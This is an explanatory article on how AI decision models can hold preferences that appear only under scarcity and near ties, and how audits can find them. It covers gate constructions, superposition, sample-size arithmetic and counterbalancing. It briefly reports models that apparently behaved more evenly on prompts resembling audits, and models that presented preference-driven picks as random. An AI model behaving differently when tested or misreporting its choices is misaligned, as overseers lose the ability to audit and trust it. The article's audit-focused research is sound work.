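# Preferences in AI models that appear only under scarcity and near ties: how they stay hidden and how they are found

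## What a latent preference with conditions is

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Such models now help to choose between people by screening job applications, and *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) lists lending, housing and welfare eligibility among the uses under consideration. A model has a *latent preference* if it tends to favour options with some attribute but this tendency does not show in its ordinary decisions. Some latent preferences have conditions, meaning that they change a decision only when several circumstances coincide.

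Take a model that ranks two applicants for a research grant. Exactly one of them has a rural address, which under the programme's rules should count for nothing. Both applicants have merit scores above the bar for funding, and the programme pays out from the top of the model's ranking until the money runs out. The awards look like this:

| | Merit scores far apart (88 and 74) | Merit scores almost equal (81 and 80) |
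|---|---|---|
| Two grants left | Both applicants get a grant | Both applicants get a grant |
| One grant left | The higher score wins | The rural applicant nearly always wins, with the 81 or with the 80 |

The programme and the model in this example are invented. The model has a latent preference for rural applicants, which affects who gets money in only one of the four boxes.

### The terms, with the example

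*Scarcity* means that fewer options can be accepted than deserve to be. Here, two applicants qualify and one grant remains. In a *near tie*, the options differ very little on the criteria that ought to decide, as with scores of 81 and 80. The definition is limited to those criteria because two people are never alike in everything. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) divide the contents of a résumé into attributes that matter for the job and those that do not, and they count two candidates as equal when the attributes that matter are identical. They present this as an idealisation, which a near tie loosens from "identical" to "almost identical". The researchers also suspect that small differences are common in competitive hiring, where many applicants cluster around the cut-off. If they are right, a preference that acts only at near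 ties could still affect many people.

A *cell* is one combination of conditions in a test. The table has four cells, and the rural preference appears in the bottom-right one. An *aggregate test* reports one average over many different cases, such as the share of all grants in a year that went to rural applicants. This average can hide a preference that appears only in one rare cell. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of models that screen résumés, found no overall evidence that applicants' names affected scores, but it gives examples suggesting that names may matter for particular pairings of model and job.

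An *interaction* is an effect of one factor whose size depends on the level of another. In the example, the address has a large effect on awards when one grant remains and the scores are one point apart, but no effect when two grants remain or the scores are 14 points apart. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports a simpler interaction, between two factors. The researchers asked models which of two recipients a user should donate to, and counted how many attempts it took to get an answer. Models refused more often when either recipient ranked low in the model's preferences. When both ranked low, refusals rose by more than the sum of the two separate effects, and that excess is the interaction.

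An *attribute swap* runs the same case twice, with the attribute moved from one candidate to the other. In the first run, the applicant with 81 points lives in the country and the applicant with 80 lives in town. The second run swaps their addresses and changes nothing else. If the rural applicant wins the first run, that alone is weak evidence of a preference for rural applicants, because the extra point may have decided the result. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) makes the same point about models that judge pairs of texts, arguing that comparison data alone cannot separate the quality of a text from the judge's preference for a certain presentation.

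Swaps also work when there are no candidates. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes and told them that an estimate above a threshold would send a donation to a good cause. They then reversed the rule, so that an estimate below the threshold would send the donation. The number of spots is the same either way, so a systematic difference between the two sets of estimates must come from the rule.

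*Activations* are the numbers that the units in the model's network take on while it processes an input, so they change from one application to the next. A *feature* is a property of the input, or of the model's own processing, that a pattern of activations represents. The pattern is often a direction in activation space, where each point is a possible list of activations. In the example, activations might shift along one such direction whenever an address is rural.

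Researchers use the word "feature" loosely. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds it applied to single neurons, directions, entries in a learned dictionary of patterns and parts of a circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) notes that some authors mean the component inside the model and others mean the property in the world. In the example, the rural address is the property, and the direction is the component that represents it. A direction also differs from its strength on a given input, which *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) calls the feature activation. This would be high for the farm address and close to zero for the city one.

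A *logit* is the model's score for an answer before a final step turns the scores into probabilities. If the model must answer "A" or "B" when asked who comes first, each letter has a logit, and the letter with the higher logit is the more likely answer. The gap between the two logits can be large or small, and it can change a lot without changing which letter is more likely.

### What the word "preference" claims

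A preference here is a stable effect on choices. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in much the same way, to mean that a model reliably picks some options over others. In the rural case, the claim is that switching the rural address from one applicant to the other also switches who gets the last grant. This has to hold over many pairs of applicants, several wordings of the prompt and both orders of presentation, so one surprising award would not support the claim.

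A model can have this preference without wanting rural applicants to do well, planning to help them, or being able to report that it favors them. The tendency could be left over from training examples in which hardship earned credit and rural addresses were correlated with hardship. Gilg and colleagues looked for an internal state behind a model's choices and found one that predicts them, but they say their experiments do not test for consciousness or welfare.

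A model that has a preference in one setting may not have it in another. Betley and colleagues infer a model's values from what it says and does, but they do not assume that it pursues those values everywhere. A model may act in its developer's interest in one context and not in another. Slama and colleagues found that five models ranked organisations consistently and gave donation advice that matched their rankings, but found no evidence that the models did better work on complex multi-step tasks for the recipients they ranked higher. A full description of any model's preference therefore has to include the settings in which it operates. The rural preference is unusual only in that its settings are so narrow.

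### Gated, masked and arbitrary choices

Suppose an auditor has a set of past decisions from the bottom-right cell, and the rural applicant won most of them. At least three mechanisms could have produced this pattern.

The model might have a *gated preference*, one whose internal signal is absent until its conditions hold. In that case, nothing inside the model counts in the rural applicant's favour until only one grant remains and the scores are nearly tied.

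It might instead have a *masked preference*, where the signal is present in every cell but usually doesn't change the outcome. With two grants, both applicants get one whatever the model prefers, and with a 14-point gap, merit outweighs the signal. A masked preference always adds a small weight to one side, whereas a gated preference adds it only when the conditions hold.

The third possibility is that the model has no preference about addresses. It must name a winner among nearly equal applicants, so it picks at random or takes whichever file comes first. If the office sorts its files by postcode and rural postcodes come early, picking the first file will produce a long run of rural winners.

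Reversing the order of the files and repeating the runs shows whether the model is choosing arbitrarily. If the winner changes with the order, the model was choosing by position. If the wins are spread evenly over repeated runs, it was choosing at random. If it gives the last grant to the applicant with the rural address in both orders, and still does so after the addresses are swapped between files, it has a preference, either gated or masked.

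Repeating a prompt with the files in the same order is no substitute for changing the order, because a model that habitually picks the first file can give the same answer every time. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a large evaluation of models as judges, found two judges in commercial use that agreed with themselves on repeated runs more than 95% of the time and still had a severe position bias.

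This confusion is most likely in near ties. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that position bias is strongest when the options differ little in quality. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) found that two judge models often picked a winner between answers that they scored nearly equally when rating each one separately. A model with no rural preference is therefore most likely to produce a false alarm in the same cell where a real preference would show.

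Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, documented such a false alarm. They gave models pairs of résumés, one with and one without a paragraph that hinted at the applicant's ethnic background, and forbade ties. The models overwhelmingly chose the résumé that came first. They also tended to favour the longer, more complete one, and a paragraph with no ethnic hint did best of all. The selection-rate ratio against an Anglo comparison group was 0.39, which looks like severe discrimination. When Chen and Xiao allowed ties, seven of the nine models called at least 94% of the pairs equal, and the disparity disappeared. Because length can affect the choice, a swap should give both grant applicants addresses of about the same length, or the model may be responding to the extra text.

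An auditor who relies on a model's own account can also mistake a real preference for chance. Betley and colleagues asked models to break a tie for an undecided user by choosing at random between two leisure activities. Several models' picks followed preferences they had stated in separate conversations, but the models mostly presented those picks as random.

A gated preference and a masked one can produce exactly the same awards in all four cells, so telling them apart requires comparing the logits in a case that the preference cannot decide. With one grant and scores of 88 and 74, swapping the applicants' addresses does not change which score wins. If the swap shifts the logit margin towards whoever has the rural address, the preference is masked. If the margin does not move, the preference is more likely gated, though a later step in the model could be cancelling the signal. Only examining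 the activations can settle that.

Looking inside the model can mislead. The model has read the address in every cell, so a feature for "rural" may well be active in every cell, whichever of the three mechanisms is at work. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research into the internal mechanisms of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge caution about what the presence of information in a network can prove. Gilg and colleagues distinguish descriptive representations, such as an ice cream being cold, from evaluative ones, such as it being good. A record that the applicant lives on a farm is descriptive. A signal that counts towards giving her the grant is evaluative, and it has to be absent in the gated case and present in the masked one.

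### Neutral in one test, partial in another

An auditor who tests the rural model only with two grants, or only with wide gaps in merit, will report that it is neutral. A colleague who tests it with one grant and a narrow gap will report a strong preference. Both reports are correct for the cells they tested, and they differ because those are different cells of the same interaction.

The form of the question can unintentionally change whether a test involves scarcity or forces the model to break a tie. If the auditor asks for a separate rating of each applicant, the applicants aren't competing, so there is no scarcity. If the auditor lets the model divide the money, it can split the last grant evenly and avoid breaking the tie. Lukk gave 14 models requests for financial help and varied the task in this way. Claimants from ethnic minorities came out slightly ahead when the models rated requests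 one at a time, but some of the same groups fell slightly behind when the models ranked requests side by side.

In Lukk's third task, models divided $10,000 among appeals. When the appeals in a prompt were identical except for the names, nearly all the models split the money equally. When the appeals also told different stories, which made the comparison between groups less obvious, the gaps between groups were roughly three to four times as large. Lukk suggests that the models may have recognised the obvious version as an audit. He also allows that the prompts may only have resembled bias tests from training, or that an equal split may be the right answer to identical appeals. On any of these readings, a test built from obvious near-duplicates would understate the gaps the same models show with more realistic requests.

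Whether the model may decline to choose matters just as much. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o valued human lives equally across nationalities when it had a neutral option, but ranked them by country when it did not. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which compared ways of eliciting preferences from 24 models, concludes that forced choices often impose a preference on a model that may have none. That describes the arbitrary chooser well, but a masked preference could produce the same pair of results, because a neutral option lets the model answer without using the preference. When the programme has one grant left and no provision for splitting it, there is no neutral option, so the test has to leave it out too. An attribute swap in both orders then shows whether the forced choice created the pattern or revealed it.

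## How a model can keep a preference silent

A network can hold the gated preference for rural applicants with only four standard units called rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU adds up its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, so ReLU(0.8) is 0.8 and ReLU(−0.2) is 0. Three of the units detect a near tie, and the fourth acts as the gate.

### A gate made of four units

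The gate computes

h = ReLU(c + t + a − 2)

Scarcity, c, is 1 when one grant remains for two qualified applicants and 0 when there are two grants. The attribute, a, is 1 when exactly one applicant has a rural address. Closeness, t, falls from 1 at an exact tie to 0 at a wide gap. None of the three can exceed 1, so their sum exceeds 2 only if all of them are above 0. When the sum exceeds 2, the network adds 1.5 × h to the logit for ranking the rural applicant first.

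The other three units compute closeness from the merit gap d, which is the rural applicant's score minus the rival's:

t = [ReLU(d + e) − 2ReLU(d) + ReLU(d − e)] / e

The constant e is the gap at which a case stops counting as a near tie, here 5 points. At d = 0 only the first term is nonzero, so t = 5/5 = 1. At d = 2 the terms are 7, −4 and 0, so t = 0.6. At d = 5 the first two terms cancel, so t = 0, and it stays there for larger d because the three slopes (1, −2 and 1) add up to zero. t also falls to 0 when the rural applicant is 5 points behind, and stays there for larger gaps. The graph of t against d is a tent with its peak at the tie.

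The gate gives these values on four inputs:

| Input | c | t | a | c + t + a − 2 | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One grant, rural 80 against 81 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Two grants, rural 80 against 81 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | −0.2 | 0 |
| One grant, rural 74 against 88 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One grant, 80 against 81, no rural address | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |

The last three rows are *near misses*, inputs that meet only some of the conditions. An auditor who tried only these would not see the preference in the unit's output.

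A scarcity gate also needs information that a model may not have. The network can compute c only if the prompt indicates how many grants remain. If the office asks for a ranking without disclosing its budget, a scarcity gate cannot work. If a preference still shows up only in scarce cases, that pattern must come from how the office hands out the money.

### Why gradients miss a silent unit

A gradient measures how fast an output changes when an input changes very slightly. Some methods for explaining a model's answer use gradients to estimate how much each part of the prompt mattered. With two grants and scores of 80 and 81, the sum inside the gate is −0.2. Raising *a* from 1 to 1.01 moves the sum to −0.19, and the output is still 0. The gradient through the gate is therefore zero, and these methods assign no importance to the address.

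That is a correct account of the two-grant case, but it carries no information about what happens when one grant is left. Collecting more ordinary cases does not help, because an average of zeros is zero. Some methods average the gradient along a path from one input to another, and they pick up the gate only if the path passes through a region where all three conditions hold. (In the wide-gap row the sum is exactly 0, where software by convention also sets the gradient to zero. Subtracting 2.1 instead of 2 removes this edge case.)

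The same zero output keeps training from directly changing the gate. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. When a unit is silent, small changes to its incoming weights leave its output at 0, so they don't affect the error. Its outgoing weight has no effect either, because it is multiplied by 0. A developer could fine-tune the model on a million two-grant cases without any of them directly changing the gate.

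The exact zero in the constructed example would be only approximate in a deployed model. Many language models use smooth functions in place of ReLU, and these have a gradient close to zero only when the input is well below the threshold. Training can also change the earlier features that feed the gate, and it often includes a penalty that slowly shrinks all weights.

### A constant lean that usually loses

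The masked version needs no gate. The logit for ranking the rural applicant first, measured against a logit of zero for the rival, is

m = d + 1.5

in every case. Each point of merit is worth one logit, and the rural address is worth one and a half. The probability of ranking the rural applicant first is 1/(1 + exp(−m)). At an exact tie, the lean raises this probability from 50% to 82%. When the rural applicant is 8 points behind, it rises from 0.03% to 0.15%.

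The table compares the two versions in the four cells, with the rural applicant scoring lower. "Signal" is the amount the address adds to the logit.

| Cell | Version | Signal | Logit | Ranked first | Who gets a grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two grants, 74 against 88 | Gated | 0 | −14 | Town applicant | Both |
| | Masked | 1.5 | −12.5 | Town applicant | Both |
| Two grants, 80 against 81 | Gated | 0 | −1 | Town applicant | Both |
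| | Masked | 1.5 | 0.5 | Rural applicant | Both |
| One grant, 74 against 88 | Gated | 0 | −14 | Town applicant | Town applicant |
| | Masked | 1.5 | −12.5 | Town applicant | Town applicant |
| One grant, 80 against 81 | Gated | 1.2 | 0.2 | Rural applicant | Rural applicant |
| | Masked | 1.5 | 0.5 | Rural applicant | Rural applicant |

The last two columns assume that the office takes the answer with the higher logit. If scores are whole numbers, the two versions then award a single remaining grant to the same person in every possible pair. In both versions, the rural applicant wins when one point behind but loses when two points behind. If the office instead sampled answers according to their probabilities, the rural applicant with 80 points would win 55% of the time under the gated version and 62% under the masked one.

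The versions rank the applicants differently in one cell, where there are two grants and the scores are nearly equal. The masked model puts the rural applicant first there, and the gated model does not. An office that archives its rankings could therefore find evidence that it would lose if it archived only its awards. However, this evidence can't distinguish the masked model from one with a gate on closeness but none on scarcity, which would also rank the rural applicant first in that cell.

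Gradients can expose the masked version even where the lean changes nothing. The gradient of the logit with respect to the address is 1.5 in all four cells, but the gradient of the *probability* is only a few millionths for an applicant 14 points behind, because the probability curve is almost flat there.

### Why an interaction can depend on the scale

The masked preference raises the rural applicant's chances by 32 percentage points at a tie and by about 0.12 percentage points when that applicant is 8 points behind on merit. An analyst who compares percentages will find that the effect of the address depends strongly on the merit gap, and may conclude that something inside the model switches on near ties.

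The lean multiplies the odds of ranking the rural applicant first by about 4.5, both at a tie and when that applicant is 8 points behind. The logit is the logarithm of those odds, so the lean adds 1.5 to it in both cases and the interaction disappears. With one grant left, the gated version adds 1.5 to the logit at a tie and nothing at 8 points behind. Conditional behaviour therefore does not by itself prove that there is a gate, because an ungated lean can also produce it.

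The choice of scale is an old problem in the study of human decisions. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, treated the probability of choosing one option over another as an increasing function of a difference in value. He noted that two well-developed models of choice use different functions, the logistic curve and the normal curve. If an analyst converts the masked model's probabilities with the normal curve, the lean is 0.91 units at a tie and 0.43 units at 8 points behind, so the interaction reappears.

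The logistic scale is probably the right one for a language model that answers immediately, because the model's final step converts logits to probabilities in this way. The case is weaker for models that write out their reasoning first. Their final logits depend on that reasoning, which can vary between runs, so the share of wins over many runs may not follow a logistic curve in the merit gap.

### How a network finds room for rare combinations

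Research on *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, shows why even a peculiar unit, such as one that responds to scarce, tied, rural cases, can take up little capacity.

Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to squeeze several features through a narrow layer and then reconstruct them. When the features were active often, a network with two dimensions stored only the two most important features, one in each dimension. When the features were active more rarely, it stored the four most important ones as two pairs of opposite directions. Reading one feature then also picks up traces of others, but this interference is infrequent because rare features are seldom active together. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) generalizes that packing features this way does less harm when they are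 rare or unimportant, but cautions that its diagram of the effect is conceptual and does not describe every layer of every model.

Storing features is easier than computing new ones from them, which is what a gate has to do. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) studied a network that must detect every pair of features that occur together. The obvious design uses one unit per pair, so 1,000 features would take 499,500 units. Each unit computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is the grant gate with two conditions instead of three.

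In their alternative, each unit receives a random subset of the features and fires when at least two of them are present. A later layer detects a particular pair by averaging all the units whose subsets contain both members. Each unit also responds to other pairs, but if few features are active at a time, the averaging makes these errors small. Hänni and colleagues prove that the number of units then needs to grow only about as fast as the square root of the number of features, ignoring logarithmic factors, even when the inputs are themselves in superposition.

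Those logarithmic factors matter at realistic sizes. In the easier case, where every feature has its own input, the bound in the proof includes the logarithm of the number of features, raised to the eighth power. For 1,000 features, that factor alone is about 5 million, ten times the number of units in the obvious design. Hänni and colleagues acknowledge that their results are asymptotic, meaning they describe what happens as the number of features grows very large.

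Sharing also has a limit. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) analyses networks that compute many conjunctions at once, including conjunctions of more than two conditions. A survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), compares the layer widths needed to store and to compute features. The width needed only to store sparse features grows with the logarithm of their number. The width needed to compute them with Adler and Shavit's construction grows roughly with the square root of their number, and their lower bound leaves little room for improvement. A network can therefore hold many more conjunctions than it has units, but each one still uses some capacity.

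Gates leak when features share units. If interference adds 0.3 to the sum inside the grant gate, a near miss at −0.2 becomes 0.1 and the gate opens slightly. Hänni and colleagues also show that some features are represented too faintly to combine. A plane can separate the cases with such a feature from those without it, but no single layer of units can make the conjunction of two such features separable. A working gate therefore needs clean representations of scarcity, closeness and address. A real network might fall between the two versions, with a small constant lean and a larger gated one on top.

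Training may not find such solutions. Shi and colleagues review experiments in which a network with 50 hidden units had to apply a simple nonlinear function to each of 100 sparse inputs. In an early experiment, the network seemed to compute more functions than it had units, but this advantage disappeared when researchers removed a mixing term from the task. Without that term, a network trained with the usual squared error computed the function for half of the inputs and ignored the rest. It learned to share units among all the inputs only when the training objective penalized large errors more heavily. A network may therefore fail to keep rare functions even if it is able to compress them.

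Finding a conjunction inside a network does not show that the network uses it. Hänni and colleagues prove that a suitable readout can recover every pairwise conjunction from a sufficiently wide layer with random weights. Shi and colleagues conclude that a successful readout may detect functions that are available even in random activations. An auditor who can read "scarce, tied and rural" from a model's activations has therefore not yet shown that this conjunction affects any award.

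### Why training might leave the preference in place

Suppose a fifth of training cases are scarce, a twentieth are near ties and a tenth have exactly one rural applicant. If these properties are independent, one case in a thousand has all three. Training corrects a gate only on that one case, because the gate is inactive on the other 999.

The masked lean is active in every case that includes one rural applicant, but training on most of those cases barely corrects it. Under the standard training objective for such choices, the correction equals the model's probability of choosing the rural applicant minus the share of training labels that favour that applicant. At a tie with evenly split labels, this is 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32. When the rural applicant is eight points behind and labels follow merit alone, it is 0.0015 − 0.0003, or about 0.0012, so one tie corrects the lean about 270 times as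 strongly as one such wide-gap case.

The masked version still has an advantage, because near ties with two grants also correct it if the training data contain full rankings. If the data record only who received money, those cases do not correct it. These figures follow from the equations of the constructed model. Large language models may keep unwanted preferences for this reason, but that is a conjecture.

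The labels could also teach the preference. When two applicants are almost equal on merit, the labeler has to decide on some other basis. If past grant officers gave 82% of tied cases to the rural applicant, the lean that best fits their decisions is 1.5. Training would then reproduce the officers' habit rather than remove it.

Tversky's experiments give some support to part of this explanation. He asked 36 students to choose between pairs of college applicants whose profiles gave percentile ranks for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. He told them that intellectual ability should matter most but that the scores might not be perfectly reliable. By his criterion, fifteen students switched grounds depending on the pair. They mostly chose by intellectual ability when the applicants were far apart on it, and mostly by the other two qualities when the applicants were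 close. If people like these labeled training data, their labels would reflect secondary criteria mainly in the close cases. But the secondary criteria here were relevant to the choice, and Tversky built the profiles to bring out this pattern, so the experiment does not show how often irrelevant attributes decide ties in real training data.

Even if the labels contain such a habit, they give little indication of which version a model will learn, because the two versions make nearly the same predictions where most of the data lie. For an applicant 8 points behind, the predictions differ by about a tenth of a percentage point. The masked version is simpler, needing one weight where the gated version needs four units, so training may be more likely to produce it, though this too is a conjecture. Training separately on scarce cases, or using scarce cases that came from different officers, could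 make the model more likely to learn the gate.

### Tie-breaking in theories of choice

Tversky formalised the rule his students seemed to follow and called it a *lexicographic semiorder*. A chooser compares two options on the most important criterion and picks the better one if they differ by more than a threshold. Otherwise, the chooser uses a second criterion. In his example, an employer hires the more intelligent candidate unless the two IQ scores are within 3 points of each other, in which case the employer hires the more experienced one.

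The rule can produce circular preferences. Suppose three candidates have IQs of 120, 122 and 124, and those with lower IQs have more experience. The employer prefers the 120 to the 122 and the 122 to the 124, because experience decides both comparisons. But the employer prefers the 124 to the 120, because a gap of 4 points exceeds the threshold. In the main session of Tversky's college experiment, 31% of the triples of choices were circular. The best-fitting account without circular preferences predicted 20%, and the lexicographic semiorder predicted 30%. When Tversky interviewed the students afterwards, none had realised that their preferences were circular, and a few emphatically denied it.

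Tversky showed that a lexicographic semiorder can arise as a limiting case of a more general model, in which the chooser adds up the advantages of one option over another. In this account the second criterion always counts, and it decides near ties because small differences on the first criterion count as zero. The grant model could likewise give the address a constant weight of 1.5 logits and ignore merit gaps below some size. It would then break ties by address, so its preference would look gated from outside even though it was masked.

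Circular choices also cannot reveal the gate in the original example. An address is either rural or not, so both versions of the model choose as though they had added a fixed bonus to every rural applicant's score, and fixed scores never produce a circle. An attribute with several levels could produce one. Suppose applicants with 80, 83 and 86 points have remoteness levels of 2, 1 and 0, and each level of difference adds 10 logits multiplied by closeness. A gap of 3 points has a closeness of 0.4, so the more remote applicant gains 4 logits, which is enough for the applicant with 80 to beat the one with 83, and for the one with 83 to beat the one with 86. A gap of 6 points has a closeness of 0, so the applicant with 86 beats the one with 80. A constant lean towards remoteness would not produce this circle.

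Researchers dispute how many people choose by lexicographic semiorders. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reconsidered Tversky's data and other results and argued that there was no unambiguous evidence of circular preferences in individuals. In four studies of choices between gambles, Birnbaum (2010) found that most people combine attributes instead of consulting them one at a time, and that very few show the circular pattern that one prominent version of the rule predicts.

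In one test, Birnbaum checked whether changing something that is the same for both options can reverse a preference between them. This test applies directly to the grant model, because the number of remaining grants is the same for both applicants. With scores of 80 and 81, cutting that number from two to one makes the gated model move the rural applicant from second place to first. The masked model ranks the rural applicant first both times. Such a reversal is evidence for a scarcity gate, and the auditor can see it from the rankings alone.

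Some preferences may follow the opposite pattern and grow *weaker* as options become more alike. In *Implicit Preferences*, Cunningham and de Quidt (2022) describe a hiring manager who chooses the woman when a man and a woman have the same qualification, but chooses the man whenever one of them has an MBA and the other a PhD. They read this as an explicit preference for women combined with an implicit preference for men. Their model gives an option x, compared with an option z, the value

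u(x, z) = v(x) + Σ xᵢκᵢθᵢ(x, z)

The first term, v(x), is the option's ordinary value. In the sum, xᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on which form of attribute i the option has, and κᵢ gives the direction of the implicit preference (for, against or neutral). The last factor, θᵢ, is the influence of that preference, which depends on which options are being compared. The central assumption is that an attribute on which the options differ has more influence when they also differ in other ways.

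Cunningham and de Quidt offer three explanations for this. The manager may obey a rule against choosing a man over an otherwise identical woman, which no longer applies once the candidates differ in something else. The manager may care about appearances, and a choice between dissimilar candidates reveals less about attitudes to gender. Or the manager may have an unconscious association that is easy to notice and correct only when gender is the sole difference. All three explanations fit the same choices, so the choices alone cannot show which is correct.

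One test of the theory reanalysed an experiment in which people chose between safe and risky payments to themselves or to charity. Of 86 participants, 44 made at least one set of choices that pointed to an implicit preference for benefiting themselves. The available comparisons could not have revealed an implicit preference for generosity, so the result does not show how common that preference was.

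The theory matters for audits because two files can be nearly tied in merit but very different in content. Two grant applicants might both score 80, one for an excellent research plan and the other for a long record of results, and an implicit preference about addresses could then strongly influence the choice. Cunningham and de Quidt recommend looking for implicit preferences where the chooser is close to indifferent, because large differences in ordinary value would hide them. Lukk found that gaps between groups grew when the appeals for money contained different stories. This fits the pattern, though it does not show which mechanism widened the gaps.

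An attribute swap between two nearly identical files would detect the gated preference for rural applicants, but it could miss an implicit one. An auditor can test for both by repeating the swap with files that have the same merit score for different reasons.

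## Why averaged tests miss a preference confined to rare cases

Suppose an auditor tests the gated grant model on 10,000 pairs of applicants, each with one rural and one town address. The rural applicant is stronger as often as weaker, so a model with no address preference would rank the rural applicant first in 50% of pairs. One grant remains in 10% of the pairs, and two remain in the rest. The merit scores are equal in 5% of the pairs and at least 8 points apart in the others. If scarcity and ties are independent, 50 pairs have both one remaining grant and equal scores.

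The preference affects only those 50 pairs, where it raises the probability of ranking the rural applicant first from 50% to 82%, assuming that the office samples the model's answers. Over the whole test, the share of pairs in which the rural applicant ranks first rises by 0.005 × 32 = 0.16 percentage points, to 50.16%. The standard error of that share is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 10,000), or 0.5 percentage points. The shift is about a third of what chance alone typically produces, so the auditor would not detect it.

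### How many pairs a test needs

Auditors often want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power) from a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. To achieve this, the true shift δ has to be about 2.8 standard errors. With n pairs the standard error is 0.5/√n, so

n ≈ (2.8 × 0.5 / δ)² ≈ 2/δ²

The auditor needs roughly 780,000 pairs in the whole mix, where δ is 0.0016, but only about 20 among scarce ties alone, where δ is 0.32.

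The mixed test needs 40,000 times as many pairs as the targeted test, however strong the preference is. If a cell makes up a share s of the mix and the effect inside it is Δ, the average moves by sΔ. The mixed test then needs 2/(sΔ)² pairs and the targeted test needs 2/Δ², so the ratio is 1/s², which is 40,000 when s is 1/200. One factor of 200 arises because only one pair in 200 comes from the right cell, and the other because the remaining pairs add noise. The 780,000 pairs include about 3,900 scarce ties, nearly 200 times as many as the targeted test uses, and the auditor needs that many only to outweigh the noise from the other pairs. Each further condition that holds in one case out of ten would multiply the ratio by 100.

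Attribute swaps remove much of the noise. When the scores are at least 8 points apart, the stronger applicant almost always wins, so swapping the addresses gives the rural applicant one first place and one second place. Only the ties still contribute noise. The mixed test would then need just under 20,000 pairs, each run twice. This is far fewer than without swaps, but still about 2,000 times the ten or so swapped pairs that would be enough in the cell where the preference appears.

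The masked version is easier to find if the test records rankings. Its constant lean acts at every tie, whether one grant remains or two, so it affects 500 pairs instead of 50 and moves the average by about 1.6 points. The untied pairs add less than a tenth of a point, because the lean rarely overturns a gap of 8 points or more. A shift of 1.6 points is just over three standard errors, so a test on the same 10,000 pairs would detect it about nine times in ten.

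This advantage disappears if the test records only awards. Pairs with two grants then provide no information, because both applicants get one. The two versions of the model behave alike in the remaining 1,000 pairs, 50 of which are tied. The rural share rises by 1.6 points, but with so few pairs the standard error is also 1.6 points. To detect either version, the auditor would need about 7,800 scarce pairs, and so would have to collect about 78,000 pairs in all.

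Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) ran into a similar shortage in a real audit, *LLM GerryMandering*. They generated 10,000 fictional Indian personas with six identity attributes and asked language models to rate each one on questionnaires about personality and mental health. Even so, 47 combinations of caste and social class had fewer than 50 personas each, and the researchers left them out of the main test. Using sets of matched personas that differed only in the attributes of interest, they then found that caste and class interacted in 12 of 13 open models.

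### Opposite effects that cancel

A large enough sample overcomes dilution, but it doesn't help when opposite effects cancel out. If a model favours the rural applicant by 32 points in half of its cases and the town applicant by 32 points in the other half, it chooses each applicant 50% of the time on average, however many cases the auditor runs.

Auditors swap the order of options to remove position bias, but this can make a model's opposite choices cancel out in the average. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) gave nine models 18 dilemmas in which two values conflict. Each model answered each dilemma 40 times with a single letter, and the researchers switched the labels A and B for half of the runs. On one dilemma, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 answered B in all 20 runs under each labelling, a pattern the researchers call *position lock*. The value it chose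 therefore flipped with the labels, and the average was 50%, the same as for a model with balanced views.

The researchers summarised each model's choices with an index that is 0 if the choices on every dilemma are evenly split and 1 if the model always picks the same option in each dilemma. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.06, which looks almost perfectly neutral, but on all 18 dilemmas it usually chose the same letter whichever way the options were labelled. When the researchers enabled reasoning, the index rose to 0.63 and the share of dilemmas showing this letter habit fell to 22%. They conclude that the low score measured the letter habit and could not support a conclusion about the model's values, but they do not claim that 0.63 is its true level of commitment.

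Won and colleagues estimate that a truly indifferent model would appear locked, favouring the same letter under both labellings, on about a third of the dilemmas by chance. Claude Sonnet 5 was locked on 9 of 18 dilemmas, which was not clearly above that level. Won and colleagues recommend reporting the locked share next to every index and comparing it with the share expected by chance.

A locked model can still have a preference about content. Suppose the grant model adds 2 logits for the file listed first and 1.5 for a rural address, and the office takes the higher logit. At a tie, the rural applicant wins by 3.5 logits when listed first and loses by 0.5 when listed second. The rural applicant's win rate averaged over both orders is therefore 50%, and an auditor who looks at each order separately sees only that the model picks the first file. To find the preference, the auditor has to vary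 the merit gap as well. With whole-number scores, a rural applicant listed second needs a one-point lead to win, while a town applicant listed second needs a four-point lead.

### Several modes of choice behind one ranking

An average can mislead even when every test case is a tie under scarcity. The grant model might lean towards the rural applicant in half of its runs and towards the town applicant in the other half, perhaps because of small differences in how it begins its reasoning. The two leans would then average out to 50%. An auditor who repeats that one pair and records only the winner cannot distinguish this model from one that tosses a fair coin.

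Patterns across several pairs can be more informative. Suppose a model ranks three options A, B, C in a third of its runs, B, C, A in another third and C, A, B in the rest. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in two thirds of runs. One ordering with independent random noise could not produce this cycle, because it would satisfy *strong stochastic transitivity*. Under this condition, if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, A beats C at least as often as the larger of those two rates.

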